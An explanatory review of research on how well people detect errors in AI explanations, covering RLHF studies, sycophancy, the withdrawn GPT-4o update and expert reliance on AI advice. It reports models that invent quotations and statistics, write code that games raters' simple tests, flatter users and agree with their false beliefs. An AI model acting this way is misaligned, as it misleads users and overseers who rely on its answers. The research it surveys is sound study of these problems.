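Readers notice contradictions more easily than other flaws. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions weren't assigned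 at random, so part of the gap may come from differences between the questions.

Contradictions within an explanation also helped people in the fact-checking experiment, where they were the most common reason (41% of cases) for correctly rejecting a wrong explanation by GPT-3.5. In one case, the model rejected a claim about where a man had died and been buried, then gave details that confirmed it. This clue will become less useful if newer models contradict themselves less often, since a consistent explanation can still be wrong.

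Readers also notice some gaps in logic. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their answer. One group saw only a label, "true" or "false", while the other also read an explanation by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to justify the label.

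Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and adding an explanation raised it by a further 0.32. Explanations also made people doubt true headlines more than the wrong labels alone did. Danry and colleagues had selected the most relevant and coherent explanations, so these results show how persuasive deliberate deception can be. They don't measure how persuasive a chatbot's accidental errors are.

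For false headlines, explanations were less persuasive when they were logically invalid, meaning that the label wouldn't follow even if the stated reasons were true. "Spain is in the Schengen area, so you need insurance" is invalid because the conclusion needs another premise. "All visitors to the Schengen area need insurance, and Spain is in it, so you need insurance" is valid, but its first premise is false. The woman in Leeds might notice the gap in the first version by thinking about it, but she would need outside knowledge to reject the second.

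People's scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a measure of careful thinking, made no reliable difference to how much wrong feedback influenced them. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after reading a wrong explanation.

The paper also reports that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional, but a simpler possibility is that people start out closer to the truth, which gives deceptive explanations more room to shift their ratings. For example, someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one.

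Missing steps in an argument are especially easy to overlook. *Critical or Compliant?* tested readers on flawed chains of reasoning and found that they detected few of the omissions. One reason may be that readers supply the missing step themselves, as they do in everyday conversation. The paper also found that people who agreed with the model's verdict and trusted the model more tended to detect fewer errors. The correlation doesn't show whether trust made them read less carefully or missing the flaw led them to trust the model.

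### Formats that people like

Developers could try to make explanations easier to check by changing their layout, but people's opinions are a poor guide to which layouts work. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people said one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for traces. Yet the arguments came from a different model that had seen only the finished answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a trace that is hard to follow may be a warning sign.

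Lim, Shin and Hong compared six formats more directly in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026). They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in each format and kept only the problems it solved correctly every time. They then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 solutions. The 50 participants had to find the error and identify its type.

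Participants in Lim and colleagues' study preferred solutions that started with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at noticing and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they also reported more errors in solutions that had none, expressed high trust and were less willing to check. The researchers suggest that an orderly structure can make reasoning look easier to understand while hiding its errors or drawing attention to the wrong place.

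*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents a reasoning format designed for checking. The format divides a solution into self-contained steps, each with a goal, premises and a result. Readers can click on a step to see which earlier ones it depends on, and can correct an error at the step where it occurs. In an online experiment, 37 people used this format and 43 read ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Each person checked four answers to math word problems, and two of the answers were wrong.

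| | New format | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one wrong answer | 13 of 37 (35%) | 24 of 43 (56%) |

People found the new format easier to use and more useful, but they didn't judge the answers more accurately. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. So could the difference in the last row, though it is almost large enough to rule that out. Schröppel suggests that the length of the solutions may have cancelled out the benefits of the design. Repeating the context in every step made them about three times as long, so people had to check much more text for the same error.

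## Does training on human approval make models more misleading?

People often like long answers, tidy layouts and citations, even when these don't help them find errors. Developers train chatbots partly on what people like, so this training could make wrong answers more convincing. In the best-known experiment, people accepted many more wrong answers after the models were trained this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Critics later showed that two of the experiment's three training set-ups withheld text that the models needed to answer correctly, so it is uncertain whether ordinary training has the same effect. The clearest case outside the laboratory is an April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users and that OpenAI withdrew within days.

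### How ratings can rise while accuracy stays the same

People overlook errors, so their ratings are an imperfect measure of whether an answer is correct. RLHF optimises a prediction of those ratings, because asking people to rate every answer during training would cost too much. Wen and colleagues call true correctness the oracle reward, people's ratings the human reward, and the predicted ratings the proxy reward.

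Suppose people tend to approve of confident arguments with plenty of figures. The reward model learns to give such arguments high scores, and the chat model learns to write them. People's ratings of its answers then rise, but accuracy improves only if the reward model also scores right answers above wrong ones.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of RLHF with a simple formula:

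new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how strongly the training favours high scores. In this example, a model is right half the time and gives a convincing argument in 30% of both its right and its wrong answers. A reader accepts 70% of wrong answers with a convincing argument and 40% of those without one. The table shows the results for β = 1 when the reward model adds two points for a convincing argument, and when it also adds one point for a right answer.

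| | Right answers | Convincing arguments | False acceptance rate | Wrong answers accepted per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 49% | 25 |
| Reward for convincing arguments | 50% | 76% | 63% | 31 |
| Reward for convincing arguments and right answers | 73% | 76% | 63% | 17 |

In the second row, the model is no more accurate but more misleading, and a developer who looked only at ratings would think it had improved. In the last row, the model's wrong answers are just as convincing, but it gives so many fewer that the reader accepts fewer errors overall. Training can therefore make each error harder to catch and still leave people better informed.

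The formula also implies that this kind of training amplifies only answers a model already gives sometimes. A model that never tells British travellers they need insurance for Spain won't start, however highly the reward model scores that answer.

### An experiment before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks. In one, a small version of Meta's Llama 2 answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice. In the other, a small DeepSeek model wrote Python programs to solve algorithm problems. The researchers first trained both models to imitate good examples, then applied RLHF with three different rewards:

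- For the questions, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments.
- Also for the questions, a general reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.
- For the programs, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. In a pilot study, raters had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so this reward imitated their habits.

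The programming reward matched people's verdicts well, with a correlation of 0.59. This was close to the correlation between two raters (0.63) and higher than the correlation between people's verdicts and true correctness (0.49). The gold label was much stricter, since a program counted as correct only if it passed every test, and problems had 34 tests on average.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the passage questions. They had three minutes per answer and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with experience in Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had trained 45 freelancers and 20 programmers, then dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed with everything, so the remaining raters were probably better than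 average.

Each rater gave a confidence level, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in overall approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
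| False acceptance rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False acceptance rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups, but accuracy barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports that accuracy fell by 1.8 points with the general reward.

With the task-specific reward, raters were less accurate after RLHF than they would have been by guessing at random. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 points, and they probably rejected more of the right answers too. About half the answers were wrong, so the first change alone would have raised overall approval by about 12 points, but approval rose by only 6.

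The error rate rose after RLHF for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in the programming task, so a few gullible raters can't explain these results. Raters also didn't make less effort after RLHF. On the passage questions, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

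### How the trained models' answers changed

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. The untrained model's were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. When the trained model argued for a wrong answer about open-access publishing, it produced quotations with precise figures for the benefits to the British, American and Australian economies. Wen and colleagues identify these quotations as fabricated, but a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree with the answer. The trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even raters who checked the text.

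The model's arguments were also more consistent after RLHF. Before, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. Afterwards, it more often argued for the same wrong option throughout, and its reasoning errors were subtler. This left fewer contradictions to help people catch bad explanations.

In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five of a rater's tests, while the untrained model's typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the rater caught only the untrained model's error. The trained model also split its wrong programs into fewer helper functions and used more complicated nested conditions. Raters who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, and training had taught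 the model to pass that kind of check.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors from the models' internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained models.

### A flaw in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for this experiment, which they had originally planned to build on. In *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* (2025), they report that the reward models for the passage questions were given the question, the two options and the argument, but never the passage. Without the passage, a reward model can't check a quotation, so it can do little more than score how plausible the argument sounds.

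The chat model saw only the beginning of each passage, about 482 tokens out of an average of 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that about 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore usually had to guess, and training could improve little besides how it defended its guess. When the critics repeated the original training, their models chose the same letter, whether A or B, about 98% of the time.

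The researchers then reran the training for the general reward, this time using the newer Llama 3.1, giving the full passage to both the chat model and the reward model, and having the chat model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

To see which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but shortened the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on the full passages. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even with the shortened text. The researchers attribute the original decline entirely to the missing text, but this comparison suggests that the older model or its instructions also contributed.

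The original team replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design. They wanted to simulate raters who lack the time to check a long document, and they had never told the models to deceive anyone or rewarded them for doing so. They added that common training software shortens texts in this way, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

The reply is only partly convincing. Real raters do skip long documents, but the published paper didn't mention that the reward model was never given them. The people who judged the final answers had the passage, though only three minutes to use it. A company training a model to answer questions about documents would also be very unlikely to withhold most of each document from the model.

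The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained model still holds, but ordinary RLHF, with the necessary information available, might not have the same effect.

The rerun by Chandna and colleagues doesn't settle this either. They tested only one of the three set-ups and ran no human study, so nobody knows how convincing their model's remaining errors were. If the share of wrong answers that people accepted had risen as much as in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%, people would have accepted about 20 wrong answers per 100 answers after training, compared with 24 before. The number would have fallen because the model gave fewer wrong answers.

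The criticism applies less to the programming result, because the reward there came from running the program on two tests and did not depend on a missing passage. The critics did find that the training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't rerun this task. The result is still reasonable evidence that a model trained to pass a weak check can also get past people who rely on similar checks.

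### Agreeing with the user

A model can also win approval by agreeing with the person reading its answer. Researchers call this sycophancy when the model puts agreement ahead of accuracy or good judgement. If the woman in Leeds writes that she thinks she needs insurance to enter Spain, a sycophantic model tells her she does.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons of replies that Anthropic had collected for training. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, but people also favoured truthful replies. The effects were modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

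They also tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) behind Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic replies were the best of 4,096 attempts, so they were far more persuasive than a typical one.

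Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning with this preference model. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same preference model to pick the best of several replies, two kinds decreased. The models were already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so it can't be the only cause.

Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring reply from more attempts made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The same training can therefore correct some misconceptions and reinforce others.

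Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty would stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. But they haven't tested the penalty in training, and it depends on a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be implicit in how a reply frames the issue.

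How much people reward agreement depends on who they are and what they are judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three collections of human preferences. For each, it calculates how often people preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
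|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (Anthropic's HH-RLHF data) | +10.6 points | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Users of Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 points | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

Overall, raters only weakly preferred agreement, and part of that preference was appropriate because the user was right. But Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, while the annotators in five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. A developer can therefore reduce the problem by choosing raters and examples more carefully. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the preferences but didn't train models on them, so their work doesn't show how much this would help.

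Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 desirable values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had Claude write instructions for judging replies by each one. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that followed these instructions. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The difference was small but in the same direction for all 20 values.

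Giving a model information about its user can also make it more sycophantic. In one study, putting a short profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect required no further training, and it would not show up in a test that gives the model only a question.

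### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Most research on RLHF uses ratings from paid annotators. Companies can also train on reactions from their own users, which may be riskier because users judge replies about their own lives and opinions. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic advice as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that training on simulated user feedback can lead models to target particular users with harmful behaviour.

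OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, likewise attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

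Before release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update, and the company released it based on their reaction. Like the new reward, the trial measured approval, so it was poorly suited to showing that the model was gaining approval in the wrong way.

This is good evidence that the problem can occur in a product with hundreds of millions of users. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. The company also called its explanation an early assessment. The fault was obvious enough that OpenAI noticed it within days. A model that had become better at defending wrong facts might have drawn fewer complaints, because the people it misled would not have known.

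### Rankings based on votes

Approval also influences which models look best to the public. Chatbot Arena's operators turn users' votes into a ranking that companies cite to promote their models. If voters reward length or formatting, a company can climb the ranking without making its model's answers more accurate.

In August 2024 the operators introduced a correction for style. They had been estimating a score, s, for each model with the formula that developers use for reward models. They added a term for the difference in style between the two replies:

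probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + w × style difference))

The weight w shows how much voters favour a feature, whichever model produces it. If voters tend to prefer longer replies, w accounts for this, so a wordy model no longer scores higher for its length. The operators measured length and the use of headings, bold text and lists, and found that length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

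The correction is useful but covers only the features the operators measure. A reply can invent a statistic without being longer, or agree with a mistaken user without using bold text. The correction can also go too far, since the extra length in a reply may add something useful.

Companies can also tune a model for the ranking itself. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which the company had optimised for conversation, reached second place. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower.

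### Training for answers that people can check

Training can also make errors easier to find. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had a large model solve school mathematics problems and trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether each solution was correct.

The large model played both a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process, so that the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover had to write solutions that a weaker model could follow.

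Over the course of training, people with limited time also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct final answers, the solutions became harder for people to check. The helpful prover's solutions were clearer, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct.

People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, even though the verifier was improving. A developer who rewards a model for satisfying a verifier without also requiring correct answers could therefore end up with a more misleading model.

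Later that year, Wen and colleagues ran a related comparison on 160 of their 250 questions, rewarding the models for true correctness instead of the proxy. Accuracy rose, and false acceptance increased much less than it had with the proxy rewards. The training had rewarded only the answer, so the model's explanations on the passage questions were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure". On the programs, raters became more confident and better calibrated.

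Both methods require the developer to know the right answer during training, which is easy for school mathematics and much harder for medical or legal advice. For questions about documents, the rerun by Chandna and colleagues suggests the more modest step of letting the reward model compare each argument with the full passage. Their reward model scored the replies this way without an answer key, and the chat model became much more accurate.

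## Are experts harder to mislead?

Experience gives people some protection against wrong AI advice, but even experts accept a lot of it. In one experiment, very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion. This happens partly because an expert who could find an error may not see a need to look for it.

Expertise here can mean knowing the subject, knowing the mistakes chatbots tend to make, or having time to check. A travel agent who knows that British visitors to Spain don't legally need insurance could catch the error that misled the woman in Leeds. So could a frequent chatbot user who doesn't know the rule but knows that chatbots often leave out conditions such as nationality, or anyone with five spare minutes to read the official rules. A person may have one of these advantages without the others. For example, a hospital specialist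 may know medicine thoroughly but have little experience with chatbots and only a few minutes per patient.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The clearest evidence that subject knowledge helps comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for signs of cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

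| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but almost none when it was right. The suggestions were only ratings, whereas a chatbot would also have given reasons.

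Doctors trained to use AI can be misled too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

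Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose recommendations contained errors. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%, a gap of 18.3 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 37 points, twice as large. That is close to the 40-point gap between right and wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, although the tasks were very different.

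The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead trained doctors. It doesn't show how much worse they did than they would have done without AI, because the comparison group received good advice. It also had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did measure how accurately doctors answered alone. They had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the physicians then saw an answer from CORA, an assistant built on Meta's Llama 4 that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own answer. The researchers planted no errors, so the wrong answers were CORA's own mistakes. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed only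 23 right answers to wrong ones.

According to the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians were right in 48 of those before they saw its answer and in 31 afterwards, so their accuracy fell from 52% to 34%. They gave up about 35% of their right answers, slightly more than people did on Shaw and Nave's puzzles. These questions were difficult even for specialists, who got 73% of the other questions right on their own.

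But the physicians would have done even better by copying CORA every time, since it was right in 87.5% of decisions. They avoided its error in 31 decisions but ended up wrong in 67 where it was right.

### What laypeople and doctors think of the same answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how well laypeople judge medical answers. They took 150 questions with doctors' replies from an online health platform and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate. They then recruited three groups of 100 online participants, who each read ten question-and-answer pairs.

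One group tried to tell which answers came from a doctor and did no better than guessing. Another rated the answers without knowing who had written them:

| | Doctors' answers | More accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

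Participants approved of nearly all the AI answers and rated the less accurate ones about as highly as the doctors' answers. They were imagining themselves as patients, so these ratings may not predict what a sick person would do.

A follow-up experiment with physicians raises doubts about the original accuracy labels. Six physicians who didn't know the source of each answer rated the AI's and the doctors' answers about equally for accuracy. Three who did know rated the AI's answers much lower, and these three had also helped produce the original labels. Some of the "less accurate" answers may therefore have been better than their label, in which case laypeople were less gullible than they appeared. Knowing that a text came from AI made the physicians more critical of it, but the experiment didn't show that it made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

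Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's prior assessment. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets. The paper calls this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. That is too strong, because if the chatbot and the doctor usually agree, a copied assessment looks much like an independent one. The comparison also didn't measure what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

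### Programmers who can run the code

Programmers have an advantage over doctors because they can often test an answer within minutes. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) studied how well programmers used this advantage in the early days of ChatGPT. The researchers first checked the chatbot's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and found errors in 52% of the answers. The model was GPT-3.5, so that figure is now only of historical interest.

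Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, then saw pairs of answers to the same question, one by ChatGPT and one by a person. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions. Participants could search the web and run the code, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about it. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average.

The 12 participants failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of cases, and 77% of those answers were wrong. In interviews they praised ChatGPT's thorough explanations, clear structure and polite tone. One said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Six blamed their mistakes on a lack of expertise, but people who said they knew a topic well were not reliably better at spotting errors in it. With only 56 pairs of ratings, the experiment could easily have missed such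 a difference.

A larger experiment reached a similar result. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, recruited 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals. Each judged ten assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result has a required property, such as a list being in order. Developers hope people can review these short checks instead of reading all of an AI's code.

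Participants recognised 74% of the right assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, so they accepted about half of the errors. Their ability to tell right from wrong assertions (d') was about 0.6, and they were biased towards accepting. For instance, one program returned the items that two lists had in common, each item once. The wrong assertion allowed for duplicates from the first list, so it would reject some correct results. Only 10% of participants noticed the problem. Overall, participants were about equally confident whether their judgements were right or wrong.

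Experience with programming, Python, assertions or language models didn't predict accuracy. Comments explaining the assertions didn't help overall, and comments that left out a condition made people more confident than no comment did.

Poor judgement of wrong code doesn't necessarily lead to worse software, because the AI may also prevent errors. In a pilot reported in *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026), eight PhD students repaired security flaws, half the time with GPT-4o mini. The researchers expected more "fake fixes", which pass the ordinary tests but leave the flaw in place, when students used AI. They found none in 16 attempts with AI and two in 16 without it. These numbers are far too small to establish whether AI prevents such errors.

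Data from one company, in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), also give no clear sign of extra damage. Programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after a pull request (a proposed change to a program) written with AI. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they may just have been busier. The paper treats the result as suggestive, because fixes couldn't be traced to the changes that had made them necessary.

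### Mathematicians and proofs that read well

A proof can fail because of a single missing step, however convincing the rest is. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a proof by Gemini that built an elaborate argument about paths but never verified that the paths don't cross, a step the proof required. An automatic grader, rather than a person, gave the argument too much credit.

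Mathematicians find many errors in AI-written proofs. In the second round of the First Proof project, two or three mathematicians refereed each AI attempt at a research-level problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 of these proofs, after excluding one AI system whose proofs were full of errors. The referees found 24 distinct errors across 13 of the 16 proofs. *IMProofBench* (2025) relies on the people who wrote the questions, who know the subject even better. They found logical errors in 40% of the answers by Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

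These figures describe only the errors that experts found. The experts' verdict is the standard for correctness here, so a proof that fools every referee counts as correct. If each referee independently caught 70% of errors, two would miss 9% and three would miss about 3%. But referees are unlikely to be fully independent, because a gap that one finds hard to see is probably hard for the others too. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), experts graded 840 AI solutions to competition-style problems. The paper suggests that an automatic grader may pick up details that human graders overlook, although the grader missed some larger logical errors. Measuring how many errors experts miss would require proofs with planted errors and referees who didn't know where the errors were.

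Knowing how models fail can make graders more reliable if it helps them see where to look. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) developed detailed grading rules with its human judges. Under these rules, a proof fails if it calls a step trivial when the reason isn't obvious, skips long calculations, or cites a theorem that nobody can readily find. A judge following such rules has to question "clearly, it follows that" instead of taking it as a sign of competence.

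Computer-checked proofs remove most of this work. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, so elegant prose has no effect on the result. Readers still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they think it means. If its assumptions contradict each other, for example, anything follows from them, and the program will accept a proof that establishes nothing of interest. Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, but it still requires care. The programmers in the study by Kaufman and colleagues were also comparing short formal statements with English descriptions, and they accepted half of the wrong ones.

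### Why an expert may not look

Experts tend to investigate when something seems wrong, and a well-written error may not seem wrong. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study of 22 professional analysts who first checked what steps the AI had taken, and waited until something looked wrong to check whether the results made sense. Kaufman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked ten more programmers to think aloud. These programmers often tested an assertion with an example that might break it, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. In the main experiment, people who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted it spent 97.

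Experts may also stop checking an answer once they see evidence that seems to support it. The physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues had to say whether CORA's citations supported its answer. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they abandoned their answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought the citations supported CORA, but in only 2 of the 25 where they did not. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the questions with apparent support may also have been harder. But these physicians had looked at the sources, so they weren't misled simply because they skipped the evidence.

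AI advice can also mislead experts by agreeing with their mistakes, because they have little reason to reconsider an answer that a second opinion supports. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's advice matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced the mistake.

Omissions are difficult for a different reason, because nothing on the page arouses suspicion. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis distinguishes a duplicated routine, which a reviewer can see, from a missing test, which the reviewer has to think of.

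Experts can also reasonably skip checking to save time. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that writes 100 mathematics papers, 99 of them entirely correct. If each takes a day to check, a mathematician would spend 100 days looking for one error and might still miss it. With human authors, readers gradually learn whose work needs more attention. The essay argues that ten papers with computer-checked proofs would be worth more than these 100.

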